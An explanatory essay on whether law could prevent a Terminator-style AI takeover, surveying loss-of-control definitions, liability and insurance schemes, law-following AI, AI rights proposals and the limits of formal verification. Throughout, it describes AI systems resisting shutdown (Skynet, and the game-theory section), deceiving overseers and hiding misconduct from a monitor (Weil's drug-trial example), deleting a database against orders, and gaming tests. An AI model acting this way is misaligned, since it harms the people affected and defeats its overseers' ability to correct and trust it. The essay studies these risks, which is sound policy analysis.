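# Could law prevent a machine uprising like the one in the Terminator films?

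## The uprising in the films and the points where law could act

The *Terminator* films are an American science-fiction series that James Cameron began in 1984. Their villain is Skynet, a computer system that runs the defences of the United States and starts a nuclear war against humanity. The backstory, from the building of Skynet to the first missile launch, is the part that matters for whether law could prevent such an event. Most of what happens on screen, especially the time travel and the robots, is irrelevant to that question.

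### The story of Skynet

In the first film, the company Cyberdyne Systems builds Skynet for the American commands responsible for nuclear forces and air defence. A soldier from the future remembers that people connected the defence computers to everything and trusted them to run it all. Skynet comes to treat all humans as a threat, including Americans, and begins a war of extermination.

The second film (1991) gives the order of events. Cyberdyne becomes the military's largest supplier of computer systems, and its computers fly stealth bombers without crews. Congress passes a bill to fund Skynet. Skynet goes online on 4 August 1997, and "human decisions are removed from strategic defense" (quoted in Filmsite's *Terminator 2* summary). On 29 August it becomes self-aware. Its operators panic and try to switch it off, and Skynet launches missiles at Russia, expecting Russia to strike back at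 the United States. Russia does, and three billion people die.

The heroes of the second film destroy Cyberdyne's research, but the third (2003) reveals that this only delayed Skynet. Cyber Research Systems, a software developer inside the US military, has obtained Cyberdyne's patents and built it. When a virus spreads through the world's computers, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff presses the general in charge to activate Skynet against it, not knowing that the virus is Skynet. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Terminator 3* entry describes this as a trick to make the military grant the system autonomy. The heroes later reach the bunker where they expect to find Skynet's core, but they find an old fallout shelter, because Skynet is software running on thousands of networked machines and has no core to shut down.

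### The terms for present systems

Today's counterpart of Skynet's software is a model, a program that produces text, computer code or commands. Its behaviour comes mostly from training on data rather than from hand-written code. Training sets the model's weights, the numbers that make it up. Anyone with the weights and enough hardware can run the model, so switching off one computer does not destroy it if another copy exists. Some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download. These models are called open-weight, and their developers cannot recall them.

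Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time. Laws usually identify frontier models by training compute, with thresholds such as 10^25 or 10^26 operations, because a developer can estimate compute before training starts but can't measure capability until the model exists.

An AI agent takes actions itself over many steps with little human direction, for instance by running code or using websites, whereas a model that only answers questions affects the world through the people who read its answers. Skynet is an agent in this sense, and its tools include missiles.

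### Five links from construction to catastrophe

The plot has five steps: people build the system, they give it dangerous powers, it acts against its operators, shutdown fails, and nobody else can contain it. The catastrophe in the films requires all five, so a law that reliably prevented any one of them would have been enough. Each step involves people whom a law could bind, though no law could bind Skynet itself.

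At the building stage, law could act on the developer and its suppliers, including cloud providers, which rent out computing capacity. The developer is a private contractor in the first two films, but in the third it is part of the armed forces, which a statute written only for companies would not cover. The sequels also show that stopping one developer may not be enough. After Cyberdyne is destroyed, Cyber Research Systems develops Skynet, and in *Terminator: Dark Fate* (2019), where Skynet never comes into being, a different AI called Legion, developed for cyberwarfare, takes its place. A rule at this stage must therefore cover every developer able to build such a system, in every country that has one, which is much harder than stopping a single firm.

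The military and the government give the machine its dangerous powers, so rules on nuclear command would apply at this point. In the second film, nobody appears to break the law in doing this. Congress votes the money, and handing over strategic defence is official policy. In the third film, the general is deceived and rushed. He gives way during an emergency, when officials are most likely to waive a safeguard.

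Much of the practical advice on loss of control concerns this link. In the *Loss of Control Playbook* of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) recommend that policymakers look outside the model, at the setting in which people use it, the resources and opportunities that setting offers it (its "affordances"), and the permissions it holds. They would restrict permissions to the minimum that the task needs, an old principle of computer security. They reason that researchers still poorly understand which abilities and tendencies inside a model would lead to disaster, while anyone can check whether it has access to a weapon. But they acknowledge that a sufficiently advanced system might manipulate badly informed users into giving it more access, which is more or less what happens to the general.

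When a system starts to act against its operators, the law applies to the developer who trained and tested it and the operator who is supposed to be watching it. A law can require them to test the system before use, monitor it during use, and report warning signs. How much these duties achieve depends on whether the tests detect the problem, which is first a technical question. Testing for bad aims is also not enough. Stix and colleagues distinguish misalignment, roughly when a system pursues aims its makers did not intend, from malfunction, and they expect occasional malfunctions even if researchers solved misalignment completely.

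Shutdown depends on whoever controls the hardware. That may be the operator, but it is often a cloud provider, and the developer may own neither the building nor the machines. A law can impose a shutdown duty, which requires keeping the technical ability to stop the system, known in the press as a kill switch. In the second film, Skynet's operators try to stop it only after giving it control of the missiles, and their attempt prompts it to launch them. A kill switch would have helped them only if it had worked before Skynet could respond, or if Skynet had held no weapons at the time.

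Containment is the last point where law could act, and it involves the most parties: other cloud providers, network operators, owners of computers that hold stray copies, and foreign governments. The third film presents the worst case, in which defeating Skynet means purging its code from every connected system over decades of war. A present-day frontier model needs much more memory and computing power than an ordinary computer has, so a copy could run in fewer places, and a law could more easily name their owners. Smaller models do not have this limitation. A national law also binds only the owners within that country's reach, while a copy of the weights can cross a border in the time it takes to transfer a file.

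### Loss of control

Researchers and legislators usually speak of loss of control rather than an uprising. Here the term means a situation in which an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot reliably stop or correct it. The system does not have to be conscious or hate anyone, and the second film's plot would work even if Skynet were not self-aware. The Conversation's *Terminator 2 in 3D reminds us what we've still to learn* suggests that Skynet may have reacted exactly as its makers set it up to react, by defending against all attacks. If a system's objective is to prevent attacks, and it treats an attempt to switch it off as an attack, its resistance follows from that objective, and the fault lies in the objective its designers gave it.

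Loss of control seems to require both certain abilities and a tendency to use them. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, a summary by lawyers, lists the abilities as evading oversight, carrying out long-term plans and resisting shutdown. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* itself adds that a system must tend to use these abilities in ways that lead to a loss of control. These claims are about behaviour, so researchers can investigate them without settling whether a machine has feelings.

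Some definitions of loss of control require less. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) puts the threshold at the point where developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system's behaviour. An erratic system with no goal could meet that definition, although the review only surveys evidence about systems that seek power. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* covers both systems that actively undermine control measures and people who passively cede control. It also notes that people could cause loss of control by deliberately releasing highly agentic systems. Deliberate release is the most familiar of these cases to a lawyer because it has a human culprit.

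Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) object in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* that most of this literature never defines control. They define it as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. On this view, disruption can make people lose control of something they care about, such as a food supply, even if no machine gains control of it. They conclude that AI far below superintelligence (AI that exceeds human ability across most fields) can already cause people to lose some control. This usefully corrects the films, where control passes from humans to Skynet in one night. But the definition also covers a great deal of ordinary technological failure, so a statute built on it would be hard to confine to the danger at issue here.

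The definition of "loss of control" matters because legislators have begun to use the term. Stix and colleagues found it in California's Senate Bill 53, the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, and a bill by the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal. The definitions differ. The European code describes it as humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Stix and colleagues note that this arguably covers events that have already happened, such as when a coding system wiped a company's production database after being explicitly told to change nothing. The International AI Safety Report would exclude that case because the humans regained control easily. Its 2025 edition required that there be no clear path to regaining control, which left it uncertain whether an extremely costly recovery would count. The 2026 edition makes clear that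 it would, by requiring that regaining control be either extremely costly or impossible.

Stix and colleagues propose three degrees of loss of control. Deviation causes some harm or inconvenience and is relatively easy to contain. The deleted database would be an example. Bounded loss of control causes great damage and is difficult but still possible to contain, perhaps with great sacrifice. Strict loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, as in human extinction.

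The playbook draws the line between deviation and bounded loss of control at about $1.4 billion in economic damage. This is the inflation-adjusted form of a threshold in a 2011 assessment by the US Department of Homeland Security, which counted a cyberattack on data as a national-level event if it caused at least $1 billion in losses. The line was added late in the work, to give context to scenarios already collected. The scenarios come from a review of 130 works, meant to establish what AI researchers mean by loss of control in practice. The review found 40 scenarios, but only 12 were concrete enough to estimate the economic damage. Four of the 12 end in human extinction. The estimates run from $30 billion to $550 trillion, so none of the 12 is small enough to count as a deviation.

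The playbook's figures are rough, and it states that none of its boundaries is exact. Its graph has separate axes for severity and for persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm), but it uses the same economic estimate for both, so the graph in effect plots one measurement twice. The middle category is also very wide, because the top of the scale is almost 400,000 times the $1.4 billion line. Skynet's war arguably falls inside this category, since humanity survives in the first film's future and the resistance destroys Skynet's defence grid in 2029. On a literal reading, three billion deaths would therefore count as a bounded loss of control.

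The upper boundary is also a problem. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) bases its scheme on the difference between "extremely costly" and "impossible" in the Safety Report's definition, and notes that an irreversible loss of control need not kill everyone. People might live on indefinitely in a marginal position, an outcome the playbook leaves out as too uncertain to quantify. For law, whether control can be regained is probably a more useful test than whether everyone dies, because a government can order someone to act only while people can still regain control. After that, only rules that had already taken effect could have helped.

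According to the International AI Safety Report, expert opinion on how likely any of this is varies greatly, because experts disagree about what future systems will be able to do, how they will tend to behave and how people will deploy them.

### The legal tools

Lawmakers have six main tools for acting on the people at these links. An ex ante rule imposes a duty before any harm occurs, such as a licence to train a large model, a test before release, an outside audit or a shutdown duty. Liability makes those responsible for harm pay for it afterwards, and it influences their conduct beforehand only so far as they expect to be caught and to have the money. Criminal law punishes people, and in many countries companies, for forbidden acts, which could include releasing a dangerous system on purpose or lying to an inspector. A ban forbids an activity however carefully it is done, and could apply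 to building a certain kind of system or to connecting one to nuclear weapons. Emergency powers let a government give immediate orders in a crisis, such as ordering a cloud provider to cut off a customer's machines. A treaty binds the states that join it, and is the only one of the six that can place a legal duty on a foreign government to control its own developers and army.

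## Legal theory: whom the law can deter

Most of these six tools work by deterrence, which means that people avoid an act because the law attaches a penalty to it. In the simplest version of the theory, a person compares the gain from the act with the penalty multiplied by the chance of suffering it. A $10 million fine with a one-in-ten chance of detection is then equivalent to a certain loss of $1 million, which deters someone who stands to gain $500,000 but not someone who stands to gain $2 million. The person must also know the rule, believe someone may enforce it, and have something a court can take away, such as money or liberty.

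In 1897 Oliver Wendell Holmes, later a justice of the US Supreme Court, described the "bad man", who became lawyers' standard example of a person the law can deter. The bad man cares nothing for right and wrong, and obeys the law only to avoid the consequences of breaking it. The English legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart described people who instead take an "internal point of view". They accept a rule as a standard for conduct and follow it even when nobody is watching.

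Legal penalties can do little to deter a present-day AI system. It owns nothing with which to pay a fine. A threat to delete it would matter only if it acted to avoid deletion, and such a system is more likely to resist its operators, which is the behaviour lawmakers want to prevent. O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) observe in *Law-Following AI* that modern law always directs its commands at human beings, even when it regulates a corporation or protects an animal, and that the old practice of putting animals on trial now baffles people. The law therefore governs a machine through those who build, sell and run it, who need both a reason to prevent the harm and the knowledge to do so.

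### Scherer's certificates

In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2016), the American lawyer Matthew Scherer made an early case for regulating AI in this way, but he began with reasons to doubt that anyone could. Dangerous twentieth-century technologies such as nuclear power needed large plants with workers on site, so regulators could easily find them, whereas a person can write AI software in a dorm room. Contributors to a project may live in different countries, never meet, and use parts that strangers wrote years earlier for other purposes. Scherer gives the example of scikit-learn, a free library of machine-learning code that its users had changed more than 18,000 times by April 2015. On one day that month, nine people in at least four countries made nineteen changes. Outsiders often cannot inspect the finished product, because companies keep much of the code secret.

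AI systems also do things that their designers did not foresee. Scherer describes C-Path, a program that studied breast cancer and found, contrary to medical opinion, that the tissue around a tumour predicted a patient's prospects better than the cancer cells did. Designers want such surprises, but courts are reluctant to make defendants pay for harm they could not have foreseen. If a system keeps learning after its sale, a court might treat its later experience as a "superseding cause", an intervening event that frees the designer from liability, and the victim could be left with nobody to sue.

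Scherer still thought regulation feasible, because large and visible companies were already doing much of the important work. Google, for example, had bought the British AI company DeepMind for $500 million in 2014. His reasoning still applies to training frontier models, which takes more computing power than most organisations can afford, but it applies less after training, because anyone can download and alter an open-weight model.

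His plan combines an advance safety check with liability. A legislature would create an agency of AI specialists with the power to certify systems as safe. Applicants would submit their complete source code, a description of the hardware and software used in testing, and the test results, and the agency would then run its own tests. Before certification, developers could experiment in a closed environment without facing the heavier liability that uncertified products carry. The agency might, for instance, bar tests on networked computers or on robots.

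Certification would be voluntary, and a firm's liability would depend on whether its system was certified. A person injured by a certified system would have to prove negligence, a failure to take reasonable care. Firms behind an uncertified system would face strict liability, which means they would pay even if they had been careful. The victim could also collect the whole sum from any one firm in the chain, from the designer to the operator, and leave the firms to divide the cost. If all the firms behind a certified system were insolvent, the agency would pay the victim from a fund.

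This gives careful firms a reason to submit to inspection and distributors a reason to ask questions about uncertified products. But the agency could not forbid anything. A firm could sell an uncertified system and accept the heavier liability, so the scheme is only as strong as the threat of a lawsuit. Scherer wrote that if AI poses a catastrophic risk, a stricter regime might be necessary, like that of the US Food and Drug Administration, which must approve a drug before anyone may sell it.

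### Why liability fails for the largest harms

In theory, liability gives firms a reason to spend money on safety. Someone injured by a system sues, and the court orders whoever is responsible to pay for the damage. Other firms learn from the judgment, or anticipate it, and spend on precautions until another dollar would save less than a dollar in expected damages. Damages shift what economists call an externality, a cost that falls on outsiders, back to the firm that caused it.

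Proving negligence is the first difficulty. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, the law professor Gabriel Weil explains that the victim would have to name a reasonable precaution that would have prevented the injury. Under current American law, not building the system does not count as one. Strict liability does not require proof of negligence, and American law already applies it to "abnormally dangerous" activities. Weil's essay *Your AI Breaks It?* gives the examples of blasting with dynamite and keeping a pet tiger. If the tiger injures a neighbour, its owner must pay, however careful the owner was.

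A harder problem is that a catastrophe could cost more than the firm responsible can pay. Suppose a firm worth $1 trillion has a 0.1% chance each year of causing a catastrophe that would cost the world $50 trillion. The expected harm is $50 billion a year. But if the catastrophe happens, the firm goes bankrupt and its shareholders lose $1 trillion, so the firm's expected payment is only $1 billion a year.

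Now suppose that a precaution costing $5 billion a year would halve the risk. It would be worthwhile for the world because it would remove $25 billion of expected harm. But the firm would save only $500 million, a tenth of the precaution's cost, so a firm that considers only money would reject it. Strict liability would not change the decision, since the example already assumes that the firm loses every lawsuit. The precaution would pay for itself only if the firm had at least $10 trillion to lose.

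One reader of Weil's summary suggested that the prospect of bankruptcy would be a sufficient deterrent. The calculation in this example already includes that prospect, at $1 billion a year. It leaves out other motives, such as any fear directors may have of prison, disgrace or dying in the catastrophe, which the firm's value does not limit. But it also assumes that a court would still be sitting to hear the claims, which is doubtful after a nuclear war.

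### Damages for near misses

Nobody could collect full damages after such a catastrophe. *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) therefore proposes that courts collect some of the money beforehand, by awarding punitive damages on top of compensation in smaller cases that could easily have been much worse.

He imagines an AI system that has to recruit patients for a trial of a risky drug. Honest recruitment goes badly, so the system deceives and coerces people into taking part, and hides this from its human supervisors and from another AI system that monitors it. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm. The court also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion on average. That risk has an expected cost of $2 billion, so each plaintiff receives $20 million in punitive damages as well as the $100,000. A firm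 that expects to pay such awards before any catastrophe happens has to count the risk among its costs, even though it couldn't pay for the catastrophe itself.

The example assumes that every such deployment ends in a lawsuit like this one, so the $2 billion award makes the firm bear the entire expected harm from the catastrophe. If only one in ten deployments led to such a lawsuit, the firm would expect to pay $200 million, and a court would have to award $20 billion to bring the expected payment back to $2 billion.

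For the $1 trillion firm, the result of the same calculation depends heavily on how often near misses happen. The firm already expects to pay $1 billion of the $50 billion in yearly harm, which leaves $49 billion. If it has a near miss about once in ten years, each award would have to be about $490 billion, which it could pay. If it has one about once in fifty years, the award would have to be about $2.45 trillion, and the firm would go bankrupt before paying half of it. Weil concedes that developers who are confident that near misses will be rare may rationally take more risk than is good for society.

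Partly for this reason, he would also make insurance compulsory, in amounts that rise with a model's dangerous capabilities. A firm could not deploy a model unless an insurer agreed to cover it or investors put up enough money for the firm to cover itself. Overconfident managers would then have to satisfy a more cautious outsider, and the firm would start paying for the risk at deployment rather than after an accident. But no insurer can cover $50 trillion either. An insurer's losses stop at bankruptcy, so it too has more reason to worry about claims it could pay than about larger ones.

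Weil's scheme would require a large change in American law. Courts normally award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, which plaintiffs could seldom prove in these cases. They are also reluctant to set punitive damages at many times the compensation, and in the drug trial the ratio is 200 to 1. Weil knows of no precedent for basing punitive damages on harm that never occurred. He thinks a legislature is more likely than the courts to make the change. Some pending bills would take the much narrower step of creating liability for hacking by AI agents.

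It is also unclear how a jury would arrive at a figure such as 0.2%. If it chose 0.02%, the award would fall from $2 billion to $200 million. Weil replies that any policy for reducing AI risk depends on such an estimate, at least implicitly, and that a jury would have the advantage of knowing how the system failed. This is a fair answer to anyone who prefers regulation, since a regulator would have to guess earlier and with less evidence, but it does not show that the jury's figure would be reliable.

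Weil was answering Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan (also a co-author of *Law-Following AI*) and Markus Anderljung. They see liability as a way to fill gaps until regulators write proper rules, and they worry that strict liability might hinder innovation. Weil argues that strict liability would discourage only projects whose risks exceed their benefits. He also doubts that regulators know what to prescribe, and he thinks no rules short of a global ban on developing models beyond a certain capability could ensure safety.

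Firms might also learn to prevent small, embarrassing accidents without reducing the large risk. Weil acknowledged this in a discussion under his summary, and he would base the award partly on how closely the small harm is connected to the large risk. He also accepts that liability starts to fail if a government nationalises AI, which is roughly the situation in the third *Terminator* film.

Despite these weaknesses, liability can influence a developer whatever aims the system has, provided that the developer knows of a precaution that works. Rules addressed to the machine itself face a harder test, because they must work even if the system does not have the aims its makers intended.

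### Asimov's three laws

The best-known rules for machines are the Three Laws of Robotics, which the American writer Isaac Asimov set out in his story "Runaround" (1942). A robot may not injure a human being or, by doing nothing, let one come to harm. It must obey human orders unless they conflict with the first law, and it must protect its own existence unless doing so conflicts with the first two.

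Asimov got his plots from the ways these laws go wrong. In "Runaround", two men on Mercury send a robot to fetch selenium, which they need to repair their protection against the sun. They give the order casually, and the manufacturer has strengthened this robot's self-preservation because the robot was expensive. The selenium is near something that could harm the robot. At a certain distance, the rule to obey and the rule to protect itself balance, and the robot circles there while the men's time runs out. One of them breaks the deadlock by walking into danger, because the rule about protecting humans overrides the other two.

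In "Little Lost Robot" (1947), robots keep interrupting work by dragging people away from mild radiation, so their makers weaken the rules and supply some robots that need not prevent harm to humans. People who waive a safety rule usually have a practical reason like this one. One of the modified robots later moves to attack a human.

"The Evitable Conflict" (1950) comes closest to depicting a loss of control. Machines that manage the world economy interpret their duty to protect humans as a duty to protect humanity. They conclude that humanity needs them, so they arrange small economic failures that make their opponents lose their positions. The machines are still following the rule as they interpret it, but people can no longer direct them.

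These failures happen even though the makers in Asimov's stories can build a rule into a machine so deeply that it always tries to comply, which nobody can do today. Training cannot guarantee that a system will try to comply. If a system does not aim to keep the laws, they are only words in its instructions, so they fail the test. O'Keefe and colleagues note that the Three Laws are generally not considered a serious proposal for AI safety.

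### Agents trained to follow the law

O'Keefe and colleagues propose a more flexible approach called law-following AI. Today's frontier models can already read and reason about statutes with some reliability, so developers could train agents to obey the law in general, rather than a few rules fixed in code, and to refuse illegal acts even when a user orders them. Obeying the central parts of criminal, constitutional and tort law (the law of civil wrongs) would matter most, and agents might still be allowed to take some legal risk. The law would impose duties on the agents directly, without giving them any rights. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) explains that the proposal builds on the law of agency, under which people who act for others must still obey the law themselves.

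O'Keefe and colleagues worry mainly about an "AI henchman", an agent that is loyal to its user and treats the law as Holmes's bad man does. It breaks the law whenever doing so serves the user and the risk seems worth taking. A human official given an illegal order has personal reasons to refuse, including the fear of prosecution, but a henchman considers only its user's interests.

They illustrate this with a prison. A warden wants to punish a disrespectful prisoner, so he forges a doctor's note that stops the prisoner's medicine, and the prisoner's eyesight is permanently damaged. The prisoner can sue the warden under a federal civil rights statute, and the state will probably pay. If an AI agent runs the prison and does the same thing, the prisoner cannot sue it, because the statute covers only "persons". The state is immune in their example, and the medical staff are not liable because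 the agent deceived them, so nobody has to pay for the injury.

The same problem could arise across a whole government. An aspiring dictator now needs soldiers, police and officials to cooperate, and some of them may refuse. Replacing them with AI henchmen would seriously weaken that safeguard. O'Keefe and colleagues would therefore require anyone to show that an agent follows the law before deploying it in a high-stakes government role. The Institute for Law & AI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) reports that more than forty scholars met to discuss law-following AI in August 2025, but it does not try to state a consensus.

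An AI that obeyed existing law perfectly could still do harm. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) points out that some acts are harmless when a human does them but harmful when AI systems do them at superhuman speed or on a huge scale. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) quotes a thought experiment in which someone gives an AI the world's laws and financial information and tells it to make as much legal profit as possible. The AI would probably find loopholes that humans never notice. An agent that accepted the law as a duty, in Hart's sense, might not exploit those loopholes. But the paper calls it an open question whether researchers can build such an agent, and warns that agents tend to game the measurements that would distinguish real acceptance from mere compliance.

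In the *Terminator* story, the handover of strategic defence to Skynet was apparently lawful, so a law-following Skynet would have had no legal reason to decline control of the missiles. Training it to follow the law could have helped only later, when it decided whether to launch them.

Law-following AI may not work if the system does not share its makers' aims. O'Keefe and colleagues concede that current alignment techniques, the methods developers use to make an AI behave as intended, give no strong guarantee that an advanced agent will follow the law. If training has failed to instil the developers' other aims, there is little reason to trust it to instil obedience to the law. The proposal is much more convincing as protection against a bad user with an obedient machine. If the machine is disobedient, the remaining protection is people's duty to demonstrate its obedience before deployment,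 which is only as reliable as the test they use.

### Legal rights for AI systems

In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), law professor Peter Salib and philosopher Simon Goldstein assume that an AI system's aims conflict with ours. They propose giving such systems certain legal rights so that the systems gain more from peace than from conflict.

Their argument uses game theory, illustrated here with invented numbers. Suppose that humans and an AI system can each attack the other or leave it alone. Humans might attack by switching the system off, and the system might attack by disabling the people who could do so. If both hold back, each gets 3. If only one attacks, the attacker gets 5 and the victim gets 0. If both attack, each gets 1. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, since 5 is more than 3 and 1 is more than 0. Both therefore attack and get 1, although both could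 have had 3. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

Salib and Goldstein would change the payoffs by letting AI systems own property, make contracts and sue. A system that can keep its earnings and take non-paying customers to court can gain from working for people. If that trade is worth an extra 4 to each side for as long as peace lasts, mutual restraint is worth 7, more than the 5 from a surprise attack. Each side then has a reason to hold back if it trusts the other to do the same. Peace is still not certain, because a side that expects an attack does better by attacking too.

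This proposal can pass the test that the others fail. It can work even if the system does not share its makers' aims, as long as property helps the system pursue its own aims and the system considers the consequences of its acts. Like Holmes's bad man, the machine would then have something to lose, so the law could deter it.

However, the result depends on the numbers assumed. If the system became able to seize everything and run it without human help, a successful attack might be worth 10, and trade would no longer be enough to prevent it. The protection could therefore disappear as systems became more capable, which is when people would need it most. For the protection to work, the system would also have to believe that a legislature would not later repeal its rights. And if switching off a system counts as an attack, the proposal is hard to reconcile with a shutdown duty.

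Salib and Goldstein's proposal would also require a large legal change. Fourie (2026), in *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems*, distinguishes legal personhood, the capacity to hold rights and duties, from legal agency, the ability to change those rights and duties by one's own acts. A newborn baby, for example, has legal personhood but cannot sign a contract. The AI systems in the proposal would need both, and Fourie calls legal agency for an individual non-human controversial.

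Chesterman (2026), in *From Slaves to Synths*, argues that most legal systems could make AI systems legal persons but that none should do so now. He is mainly concerned with proposals to make machines liable for harm, such as the "electronic persons" that the European Parliament suggested in 2017. If a self-driving car were a legal person, its manufacturer could tell an injured pedestrian to claim damages from the car, which owns nothing. Chesterman prefers strict duties of oversight, code that investigators can trace, and a requirement that firms set money aside for potential harm.

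Machines could own property under Salib and Goldstein's scheme, so a victim might recover part of the loss from them. But a developer could still blame the machine, which could weaken liability's deterrent effect. A system with money and the right to make contracts could also rent computing power and hire people, both of which would make it harder for humans to regain control if conflict broke out.

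## Proofs and statistics: can a legal test certify that a system is safe?

Scherer's agency would certify AI systems as safe, and O'Keefe and colleagues would require people to show that an agent follows the law before giving it a high-stakes government role. Both proposals need an official who can examine a system before anyone uses it and establish how it will behave afterwards. The official could rely on a mathematical proof or on a record of tests.

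### What the halting problem rules out

In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (2021), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues argue that no official could have a perfect method for certifying that a system is safe. They start from the halting problem, the problem of determining whether a given program, run on a given input, will eventually stop or run forever. In 1936 the mathematician Alan Turing proved that no procedure can do this correctly for every program. If such a procedure existed, a programmer could write a program that runs the procedure on its own code and then does the opposite of what the procedure predicts. The program would run forever if the procedure predicted that it would stop, and stop if the procedure predicted that it would run forever, so either prediction would be wrong.

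Suppose an inspector had a procedure that always reported correctly whether running a program would harm people. For any program T, the inspector could write a second program that first runs T in isolation, where it cannot affect anyone, and then does something harmful. The second program would cause harm if T stops, and would never reach the harmful step if T runs forever. The inspector could therefore use the procedure to determine whether T stops. Since no procedure can determine that for every T, the inspector's procedure cannot exist.

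Alfonseca and colleagues apply this to superintelligence by assuming that a superintelligent machine could run any program, on input as complex as the state of the world. They define containment as blocking the machine when it would do harm and letting it run otherwise, which would require the impossible procedure. IMDEA Networks, the institute of one of the researchers, claimed in its announcement of the result, *The challenge of controlling a Superintelligent Artificial Intelligence*, that controlling such a machine "would not be possible".

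The theorem shows only that no single procedure can sort every program correctly into harmful and harmless, but a licensing official does not have to sort every program. The official could approve only programs that someone has proved harmless and refuse the rest. If the proofs were sound and "harmless" were defined correctly, this rule would never let a harmful program through, but it would also refuse many harmless programs that nobody had managed to prove harmless. Alfonseca and colleagues accept that approximate methods could make the error rate arbitrarily small, though never zero. In an earlier version of the paper, *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues noted that nobody can prove that opening a phone app won't set off a chain of events ending in nuclear war, yet people use their phones every day. They doubted that the same practical confidence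 would extend to a superintelligence.

*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge, also objects that Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement. Likewise, engineers routinely predict what particular programs will do, and they could design an AI that does not run arbitrary programs. CSER adds that a complex system may still be unpredictable in practice.

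Even tiny programs can be very hard to analyse in practice. Alfonseca and colleagues give the example of the "busy beaver", the program of a given size that writes the most symbols before stopping. In 1989 two researchers found a candidate with five internal states, which stops after 47,176,870 steps. An online collaboration proved in 2024 that no program of that size does better. Particular cases can be settled, but this one took 35 years, even though each program has only ten instructions.

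A newer impossibility result also depends on strict definitions. In *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, Panigrahy and Sharan (2025) prove that a system cannot be safe, trusted and generally intelligent at once. They define a safe system as one that never makes a false claim, and general intelligence as always matching or exceeding human ability. A law against machine uprisings could use a weaker definition of safety that allows some false claims, such as errors in geometry.

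### Systems built to be provable

A legislature could respond to the theorem by allowing only systems whose developers can prove them safe. Engineers in fields such as train scheduling already use formal verification, which means proving that a program meets a written specification. Alfonseca and colleagues reject this route for superintelligence because a machine that could help with epidemics or climate change would have to deal with the whole world and could not be restricted to a class of programs that can be proven safe.

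Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) are more hopeful in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. They propose combining a mathematical model of the system's surroundings, a specification of acceptable effects, and a verifier that checks the system against both. For an AI that controls a chemical plant, the model might describe how the valves affect the pressure in a tank, and the specification might set a maximum pressure. The verifier would try to prove that no command from the AI could push the pressure above that maximum. Developers would have to supply the guarantee for systems above some threshold of risk or capability. They compare this approach with bridge-building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, but better engineering theory later cut the failure rate to below 0.4% a decade.

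The guarantee applies to a model of the world, so it is only as good as that model. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a guarantee proved for n steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. If ε is one in a thousand, this minimum is about 90% after 100 steps and 37% after 1,000.

Critics doubt that anyone can build a good enough model for the dangers that matter most. Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* describes the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. Engineers verified that bugs would not make the software fail, but they had not proved that the landing would succeed or that a transistor would not break. Modelling people is far harder than modelling a landing. In 2022, one of the most advanced simulations of its kind covered 20 minutes of the life of a single,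 deliberately simple cell. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing tool, adds that even a small AI model has far too many weights for present verification tools. In his view, the proposal moves the problem elsewhere, because someone must still show that the world model matches the world.

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* argues that a model can be reliable without being exact. For example, a model might predict only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees, and the guarantee would hold as long as it does. Engineers could also verify the system for short periods, monitor it while it runs, and switch to a simpler backup if events depart from the model. This seems a good answer for a power grid, but it is weaker for an agent that talks to people, because even a short conversation can have effects long after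 monitoring ends.

Proofs of narrower properties may be more useful to a legislator. A reader who objected to Dickson's essay pointed out that supporters of provable safety also propose hardware with a provable time limit or kill switch. Such a proof would cover only that mechanism, not the much larger model. It could support a legal duty to shut a system down, but it would not show that anyone would press the switch in time.

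The main public attempt to develop the wider proposal, a programme called Safeguarded AI, has changed course. ARIA, a British government research agency, set it up partly to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only through a verified "gatekeeper". *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (ARIA, 2025) said that the programme would stop selecting a team to develop specialised AI and would instead concentrate on general tools for proof, because frontier models had improved faster than expected. By May 2026, the programme's new director, Ammann, thought timely international agreement on a gatekeeper was less likely and had made cybersecurity the initial focus, according to *Safeguarded AI*. A law that allowed only provably safe systems would therefore amount, for now, to a ban on frontier models.

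### How many clean trials an official would need

Without a proof, the official has to rely on trials. If a system fails independently in each trial with probability p, the chance that it passes all n trials is (1 − p)^n. *Estimating the chances of something that hasn't happened yet* (Cook, 2010) explains how to turn a clean record into an upper bound on p. The bound is the failure rate at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance, so (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For a small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. The official can then be 95% confident that the true rate is below 3/n.

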